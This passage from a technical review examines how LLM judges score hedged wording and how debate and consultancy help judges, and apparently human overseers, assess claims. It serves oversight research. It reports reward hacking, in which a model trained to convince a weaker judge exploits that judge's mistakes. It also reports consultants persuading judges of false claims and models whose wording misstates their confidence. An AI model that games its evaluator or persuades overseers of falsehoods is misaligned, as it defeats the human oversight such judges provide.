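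Gani and colleagues changed the bins because reasoning models' confidence often stays within a narrow range, which leaves some fixed bins empty. Each of their bins holds the same number of answers and is weighted by the width of the confidence range it covers. This version leaves out confidence levels the model never reaches. QwQ-32B and a small DeepSeek model averaged between 0.66 and 0.78 on it, but these scores can't be compared with those in *MetaFaith*.

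### How well judges match human readers

The table shows the Pearson correlation between judges' scores and average human ratings. The short texts are 300 factual answers with a hedge added to each, and the longer ones are about 760 to 800 texts from several fields.

| Judge | Short answers | Longer texts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scoring method from 2024, tested in *MetaFaith* | 0.210 | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, *MetaFaith* prompt | 0.665 | 0.680 |
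| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 20 texts per call | 0.884 | 0.629 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 20 texts per call | 0.827 | 0.494 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one text per call | 0.436 | 0.599 |

The last three rows come from the June 2026 study by Gani and colleagues. The prompt and the number of texts per call can matter as much as the model, so a tester can't rely on a published correlation after changing either.

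Correlation also doesn't reflect constant errors, so a judge that scored every text exactly 0.2 too high would still have a correlation of 1. The mean squared errors for Gemini 2.5 Flash imply a typical error of about 0.14 on short answers and 0.19 on longer texts, which is large compared with the gaps that faithfulness measures.

The figure of 0.884 probably makes the judge look better than it is. The hedges in the short answers come from a survey of probability words, and the scoring prompt already contains ratings for some of the same words. The prompt also seems to mix two kinds of rating. One of its examples, which says that something is "likely to play key roles", has a score of 0.267, although people in the survey put "likely" at about 0.71. The lower number apparently comes from a dataset in which people rated how assertive a text was. A text can sound forceful without claiming a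 high probability, and only the probability can sensibly be compared with a model's confidence.

A small trained model may be better than a large judge at scoring how confident a text sounds. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) compared both with human ratings of hedged answers on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-5 was typically off by about 17 points with an earlier decisiveness prompt and 14 with a simpler one. The trained model was typically off by 7, at almost no cost. However, the researchers had discarded ratings far from the average for each intended level of confidence, which removed much of the disagreement between readers. The small model also learned from ratings filtered in the same way.

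### What models' wording reveals

Without special instructions, the models in *MetaFaith* scored between 0.36 and 0.54 on average for faithfulness. They often didn't hedge, even when their answers varied across repeated attempts. Asking them to express uncertainty helped, and telling them to reflect on their own confidence raised faithfulness by up to 61%.

Gani and colleagues found that these prompts did not make reasoning models more faithful. Training a model to reason can even make its wording less faithful. After such training, Llama 3.1 8B wrote more phrases of doubt on graduate-level science questions, and its decisiveness fell from 0.80 to 0.46, while its confidence, estimated from its internal states, rose from 0.84 to 0.89. Fine-tuning aimed at hedging may work better. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) match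 hedging phrases to the model's confidence, using the average confidence people read into each phrase.

A model might also use hedges consistently, for example by always saying "perhaps" when it is 80% confident. A tester could then use a table to convert its hedges into confidence scores. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models for this consistency. For each hedge, they averaged the model's confidence over all the sentences that contained it, then used this average to predict its confidence in new sentences. The predictions were off by an average of 0.08 to 0.16 on the same task and 0.12 to 0.29 on other tasks.

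Much of the apparent consistency in how the models ranked hedges across tasks came from counting "no hedge" as one of the phrases. Without it, the average rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3 32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Whether these models hedge at all is therefore a better indicator of their confidence than which hedge they use.

A model's hedges give some indication of how accurate its answers are. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) measured how often two models were right for each hedge they used when answering from their own knowledge.

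| Wording | Qwen model | Llama model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "I am confident", "certainly" | 79.9% | 70.9% |
| "I believe", "likely" | 41.7% | 51.2% |
| "not sure", "possibly" | 28.3% | 30.0% |
| No hedge | 58.7% | 61.1% |

The hedges are in the right order, but the confidence levels they convey don't match the accuracy of the answers. A reader who takes "likely" to mean 71% will trust those answers too much. Answers without a hedge, which made up 67% of the Qwen model's answers, also sound more confident than their accuracy justifies.

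Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, found a similar problem in five open models that were not told to hedge. The models did not hedge in 75.3% of their wrong answers. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, but hedges were so rare that they distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of only 0.56 (0.5 is chance). When the researchers removed a key detail from each question, so that any answer was partly a guess, the models hedged their wrong answers only slightly more often (27.3% against 22.3%).

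Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, propose a way to predict correctness better from a model's hedges. They first compiled the values people give to 115 phrases. With these values, GPT-4o's hedges on one set of maths problems predicted correctness worse than chance. They then fitted a new value for each phrase to the model's record of right and wrong answers, which improved the predictions. But the new values estimate accuracy, so they no longer measure how confident the text sounds to a reader.

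### Readers disagree about what "probably" means

The decisiveness score treats each phrase as a single number, but different readers give the same phrase different numbers. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) asked 94 people to put numbers on 14 phrases, in steps of 5 points. On average, the most common number for a phrase received only 28% of the responses.

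A single reader may also accept a range of confidence values for one answer. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked people for the lowest and highest confidence that each answer conveyed. Across English phrases of all strengths, the average range ran from 0.39 to 0.61, so a gap of 0.1 between decisiveness and confidence can fall well within one reader's range. Japanese readers gave strong phrases lower values than readers of the other six languages did, while Italian and Hindi readers gave the weakest phrases higher values. A judge that learned from English ratings may therefore misjudge answers in those languages.

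The average probability people assign to a word is not always useful. For "possible" it is about 37%, but many people choose a number near 0 and many others choose one near 50. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) found that 19 models put "possible" at about 51% on average, although they ranked the 11 phrases tested in the same order as people did.

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives each text a distribution of perceived confidence instead of one score. The distribution records the average reading and how closely readers agree. A simpler option is to report the range that covers most readers' judgments and count wording as unfaithful only when the model's confidence falls outside it.

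Human coders can disagree even on a coarse scale. In *Wrong with Confidence*, two coders sorted answers into three levels of certainty, with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.498. It rose to 1.0 after they reread the definitions and scored the answers again. Clear definitions can therefore make coders consistent, but ordinary readers don't have them.

### The truth of the claim can affect the score

A judge's knowledge of the correct answer may affect how it reads the wording. Belem and colleagues gave models sentences in which a named person believed something was "likely", "possible" and so on, and asked how sure that person was. Some of the statements were true and others false. The six models that best matched human readings gave the speaker 7.0 points more confidence on average when the statement was true. For "possible", the difference was 49.5 points. People showed a much smaller difference.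 These models date from 2024 or earlier, so a tester needs to repeat the test on a current judge.

This bias can make a model's hedging look informative when it is not. Suppose a model writes "possibly" in every answer. If the judge scores the word 0.45 when the claim is true and 0.38 when it is false, the scores perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones. The bias can also raise faithfulness, because a model's repeated answers usually agree more when the model is right.

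A judge that scores the same phrase differently depending on the subject is not always wrong, because people do this too. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) describes experiments in which people read the same phrase as a higher probability when the event was common or its consequences were severe. The amount that people's readings change is therefore a better standard for the judge than no change at all.

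### One model in several roles

*MetaFaith* uses Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the 16 models it tests, to extract claims, score how decisively they are worded, check them against repeated answers and grade correctness. If Gemini treats a claim as true, it may score the wording as more decisive than it is and also accept a vague repeated answer as support. These errors raise both the decisiveness and confidence scores, so the gap between them can stay small when it should be large.

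Gani and colleagues reduced this risk by using Gemini 2.5 Flash to score the wording and a small Qwen model to check consistency. Their results still depended on how they estimated confidence. Over whole reasoning traces, decisiveness had a rank correlation of 0.63 with an estimate based on token probabilities, but only 0.10 with one based on repeated sampling. Anyone claiming that a model's wording faithfully reflects its confidence therefore has to say how they estimated that confidence.

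Wording can also distort grades for correctness. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that all the judges it tested, including GPT-4o, were biased against hedged answers. Such a judge is more likely to mark correct answers wrong when they come from a model that hedges often, so it ranks that model below an equally accurate one that sounds certain. Removing the hedges before grading correctness, and scoring the wording in a separate call, avoids this.

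### Checks before using the scores

1. **Same hedge, true and false claims.** Use a fixed sentence such as "Maria believes it is likely that Lima is the capital of Peru", then replace Lima with Cusco. Ask how sure Maria is, not whether she is right. With 40 such pairs for each hedge, and differences that typically vary by 15 points, the margin of error on the average is about 5 points. Examine each hedge separately, since an overall average can hide a large bias for one word.

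2. **Claims nobody can check.** *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same kind of sentence with 20 everyday statements that the judge has no way to verify, such as how many pets Maria's boss has. The scores then depend mainly on the hedge, and the tester can compare them with human readings. If the judge passes this check but fails the one with true and false claims, the tester can hide the content of short answers before scoring them, for example as "It was probably [year]".

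3. **A round trip.** Petridis and colleagues gave a model a number, asked for a phrase that expressed it, and then asked in a new call what number the phrase meant. For most models the two numbers were close, but for a few they matched no better than chance. A judge in that group should not score wording.

4. **Human readers.** Have several people rate a sample of the real answers, in the language and at the length that the judge will see. Report the judge's typical error as well as its correlation with the average rating, and compare the error with how far one reader typically is from the others.

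5. **Different judges for wording and confidence.** Score a subset again with the two judges' roles exchanged. If faithfulness changes by more than the difference between the judged models, the test can't rank them.

6. **A constant score.** Calculate the faithfulness that each model would get if all its answers had the same decisiveness, and choose the constant that gives the highest result. A model that does no better than this has not shown that its wording follows its confidence.

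## Judging arguments instead of answers

Sometimes the judge has to decide whether a claim is true after reading a case for it, or choose between two claims after reading a case for each. A good argument can support a false claim, so rating the argument isn't enough. A confident tone doesn't help either, because an advocate sounds confident whichever side it defends.

A judge's verdict should depend on the evidence in the argument, but it can also depend on the argument's style or on what the judge already believed. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to convince a weaker judge with its critiques of maths solutions. Without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer and convinced the judge almost every time, even though many of the solutions were correct.

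In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), models argued both sides of 145 mostly moral questions. The judge chose the same side of a question 78% to 86% of the time, whichever models were arguing. This suggests the judge relied heavily on its own beliefs, though one side may also have had better arguments available.

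### Debate and consultancy

In a debate, two models defend opposite claims before a judge. Researchers proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do, in the hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran their debates as follows:

1. The tester takes a question with one right and one wrong answer and assigns each answer to a debater.
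2. Both debaters write an argument of up to 150 words at the same time, without seeing each other's.
3. In each of two more rounds, they read the earlier arguments and write another one.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks an answer.
5. The judge reads the same debate again with the debaters' order swapped.

In consultancy, a single adviser, the consultant, argues for one answer. The consultant gets up to 300 words per round, so the judge reads about as much argument as in a debate. The judge asks questions between rounds and then decides. The tester runs each question twice, once with the consultant defending the right answer and once with it defending the wrong one, so a judge that always believed the consultant would be right half the time. Consultancy is close to ordinary use because, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, a person deciding whether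 to accept one model's answer is in the same position as this judge.

Sensitivity and specificity still apply, but they now measure how often the judge accepts true claims and rejects false ones. A consultant that is equally persuasive when arguing for true and false claims raises sensitivity and lowers specificity.

### A text the judge cannot see

Khan and colleagues used questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read but the judge could not. This makes the debaters better informed than the judge even if all the models are equally capable, and the tester still knows the right answer. It also stops the judge from relying on background knowledge, as Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) note in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*. The debaters could quote the story, and a program marked the quotations that matched the text, so the judge didn't have to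 trust the debaters to quote accurately.

| What the judge had | Accuracy, model judge | Accuracy, human judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question and two answers only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| The full story | 92.5% | – |

When Khan and colleagues selected more persuasive arguments, judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancy. The selection helped the side with the right answer more in debates and the side with the wrong answer more in consultancy.

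The advantage of debate depends on whether the debaters show the judge the evidence. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) tested human judges with the same kind of hidden text. When people argued, the judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancy, and dishonest consultants deceived them 40% of the time. When models argued, the judges were right 78% of the time after debates and 80% after consultancy, which is not a significant difference. The models quoted the hidden text less than half as densely as people did.

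### People who already have an opinion

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19, such as whether cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. Half held mainstream views about the pandemic and half were sceptical. They gave a verdict and a confidence score before and after three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o.

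| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Brier score before | Brier score after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% | 0.272 | 0.231 |
| Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% | 0.266 | 0.335 |

The judges initially scored worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always stating 50% confidence. Debate made their score slightly better than 0.25, and consultancy made it much worse. They were still overconfident after debate, since stating 70% confidence every time would have scored 0.210.

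In consultancy, the conversation made judges more likely to agree with the consultant's claim but no better at telling true claims from false ones. In the published counts, judges agreed with 62% of the true claims and 39% of the false ones before the conversation, and with 84% and 63% afterwards. Both shares rose by similar amounts, so Youden's J, the difference between them, hardly moved (0.23 before, 0.21 after).

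It also helps to separate the beliefs a judge corrects from those it wrongly abandons. If a is the judge's accuracy before reading:

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × share of wrong beliefs corrected − a × share of right beliefs abandoned

For judges with mainstream views, the published figures imply that debate corrected 43% of wrong beliefs and consultancy 42%. But these judges abandoned only 13% of their correct beliefs after debate, compared with 36% after consultancy. The opposing debater therefore helped mainly by making judges less likely to be persuaded to give up correct beliefs. For sceptical judges, final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two methods.

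The comparison between consultancy and debate was not randomised. Rahman and colleagues ran the consultancy sessions first, then chose 51 of the same people for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Scores before reading were similar in both parts, but the debate judges had more practice and may have been better at using arguments.

### People and models compared

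In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people and models judge similar debates. They wrote 100 pairs of statements on ten scientific and technical topics. One pair consisted of the true statement that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and the false statement that it funded research into them and then lost interest. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the statements over three rounds. Each judge chose a statement and gave a confidence score before reading the debate and again afterwards.

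The study had 507 human participants in five experiments. Among people who judged alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after reading a debate and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy. Some of the gain from debate could be luck, because people who guessed again would be right about half the time. But another group, which read debates before discussing them, also improved, from 52.0% to 63.0% before the discussion began, though that gain was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

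The models started with much higher accuracy, probably because they had seen the facts in training. The judges in the table had no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Significant change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
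| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Two other small open models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, also became less accurate, though not significantly. Consultancy was no better. It was tested only with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, whose accuracy fell from 84.4% to 76.6%.

Carro and colleagues also instructed judges to hold a true or a false general belief about each topic. With a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the true statement 13% of the time before the debate and only 8% after it, even though one debater had argued for the truth. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4% to 20%. The prompt told judges both to answer from the assigned point of view and to change their minds if the reasons were strong enough, so they may have kept choosing false statements partly because they were following the first instruction.

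Their proposed explanation is that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when the judge has to revise a belief it already holds. This fits the hidden-story experiments, where the model judge started near 50%. It also fits the formula for the change in accuracy: a judge that is already right 85% of the time improves only if it corrects wrong beliefs at nearly six times the rate at which it abandons right ones (0.85 / 0.15 = 5.7).

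A judge also has to be able to tell which of the new information is reliable. Missing information alone can't explain why Gemma 3 4B, which had the most to gain from new information, declined the most, while GPT-5.2 improved from a high starting point.

### Judges that are too weak, or the same model

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had already found a similar pattern in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater in nine tasks and compared four judges. On questions without a text hidden from the judge, they compared each judge's accuracy after a debate with its accuracy when it answered alone.

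| Judge | Effect of debate, compared with answering alone |
| --- | --- |
| Gemma 7B (much weaker than the debaters) | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 (weaker) | Better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro (weaker) | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | Worse |

When the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B. But all four judges did best when they read the article themselves.

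Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases in which the consultant argued for the answer it had picked as correct. On the questions without a hidden text, the consultant picked correctly 84% of the time. The judges accepted its wrong choices about as often as its right ones, so J was close to 0. In debates, the judges were much better at rejecting the wrong choices and slightly worse at accepting the right ones.

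Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when a critic helps a judge. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a second copy of that model acted as the critic by agreeing or disagreeing with the solution, and a weaker model judged it. Adding the critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the rate at which judges accepted wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected about as many correct solutions as before. A single critique worked as well as a full debate.

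In these successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge checked what the critic said. Neither condition held in the other two pairings. When gpt-oss-20B was the judge, it did its own check in 82% of its correct verdicts in consultancy but only 31% in debate, where it summarised the two sides instead of working through the problem. Because the two conditions failed together, and in only two pairings, the experiment can't show which matters more.

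### What this means for independence

In a debate, a judge's verdict should depend on which claim is true, not on which model defends it or which case comes first. Having two copies of one model argue against each other removes part of the problem, because any bias the judge has toward that model's style applies equally to both sides.

Shared beliefs don't cancel out in this way. Suppose the debaters' model wrongly calculates that the coat costs 34 euros. The copy that has to defend the correct price, 33 euros, must argue against its own calculation and may do so badly. Carro and colleagues found in 2025 that models were more persuasive when they defended positions they already held, although that test used questions without a right answer. If the judge also calculates 34, the same mistake weakens the case for the correct price and makes the judge less likely to accept it. The debate then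 appears to have tested the verdict, even though all three models started with the same wrong answer.

A judge that knows too little cannot check the arguments. After reading the debates, Gemma 3 4B was right about as often as a coin toss. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found a similar weakness in people. When they had little confidence in their initial answers, models were as persuasive arguing for false claims as for true ones, but false claims were less persuasive to people who were already confident in the truth. The most useful judge therefore lacks some of the facts but can verify them when a debater presents them, for example by checking a quotation or running a line of code.

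An opposing critic can also help when the judged model learns from the judge. In the 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues, a model trained to convince a weaker judge of its maths solutions soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. With a critic limited to 150 words, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic.

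### Three checks

1. **Record the judge's belief before it reads.** Ask for a verdict and a confidence score on the bare question, in a separate call so that the judge doesn't see its earlier answer when it decides again. Then report the share of wrong beliefs it corrected and the share of right beliefs it abandoned. A judge that ignored every argument would score 0% on both, however accurate it was. Strong judges need many questions for this test. If the judge starts out right on 85% of 200 questions, it has only 30 wrong beliefs to correct, and a correction rate of 50% has a margin of error of 18 points.

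2. **Swap sides and order.** Each debater should defend both claims. Suppose model X wins 80% of debates when it defends the truth and 40% when it defends the false claim, which means that its opponent Y wins 60% when Y defends the truth. The judge's accuracy is (80 + 60) / 2 = 70%, and X's overall win rate is (80 + 40) / 2 = 60%. Without the swap, a tester who saw only X defending the truth would put the judge's accuracy at 80%. The judge should also read each debate with the two cases in both orders. This works only if the debaters write at the same time, because a reply makes no sense when it comes before the argument it answers. When debaters took turns, the judge in Carro and colleagues' 2025 study favoured the second speaker in five of six pairings. Kenton and colleagues found that a random order was enough to measure average accuracy, but a tester who relies on individual verdicts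 still needs both orders. In consultancy, the equivalent is to have the consultant defend each claim in turn and to report sensitivity and specificity separately.

3. **Compare with a judge given the source.** Run the same judge with the question alone, with the arguments, and with the source document, then calculate how much of the gap the arguments close:

share of the gap closed = (accuracy with arguments − accuracy alone) / (accuracy with source − accuracy alone)

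For the model judge in the hidden-story experiment, debate closed (76 − 48) / (92.5 − 48) = 63% of the gap, and consultancy closed 13%. If the source is available and short enough for the judge to read, the tester should provide it. If there is no source, the tester can check whether the arguments make the judge more accurate than it is alone by using questions with a verified answer key that the judge can't see.
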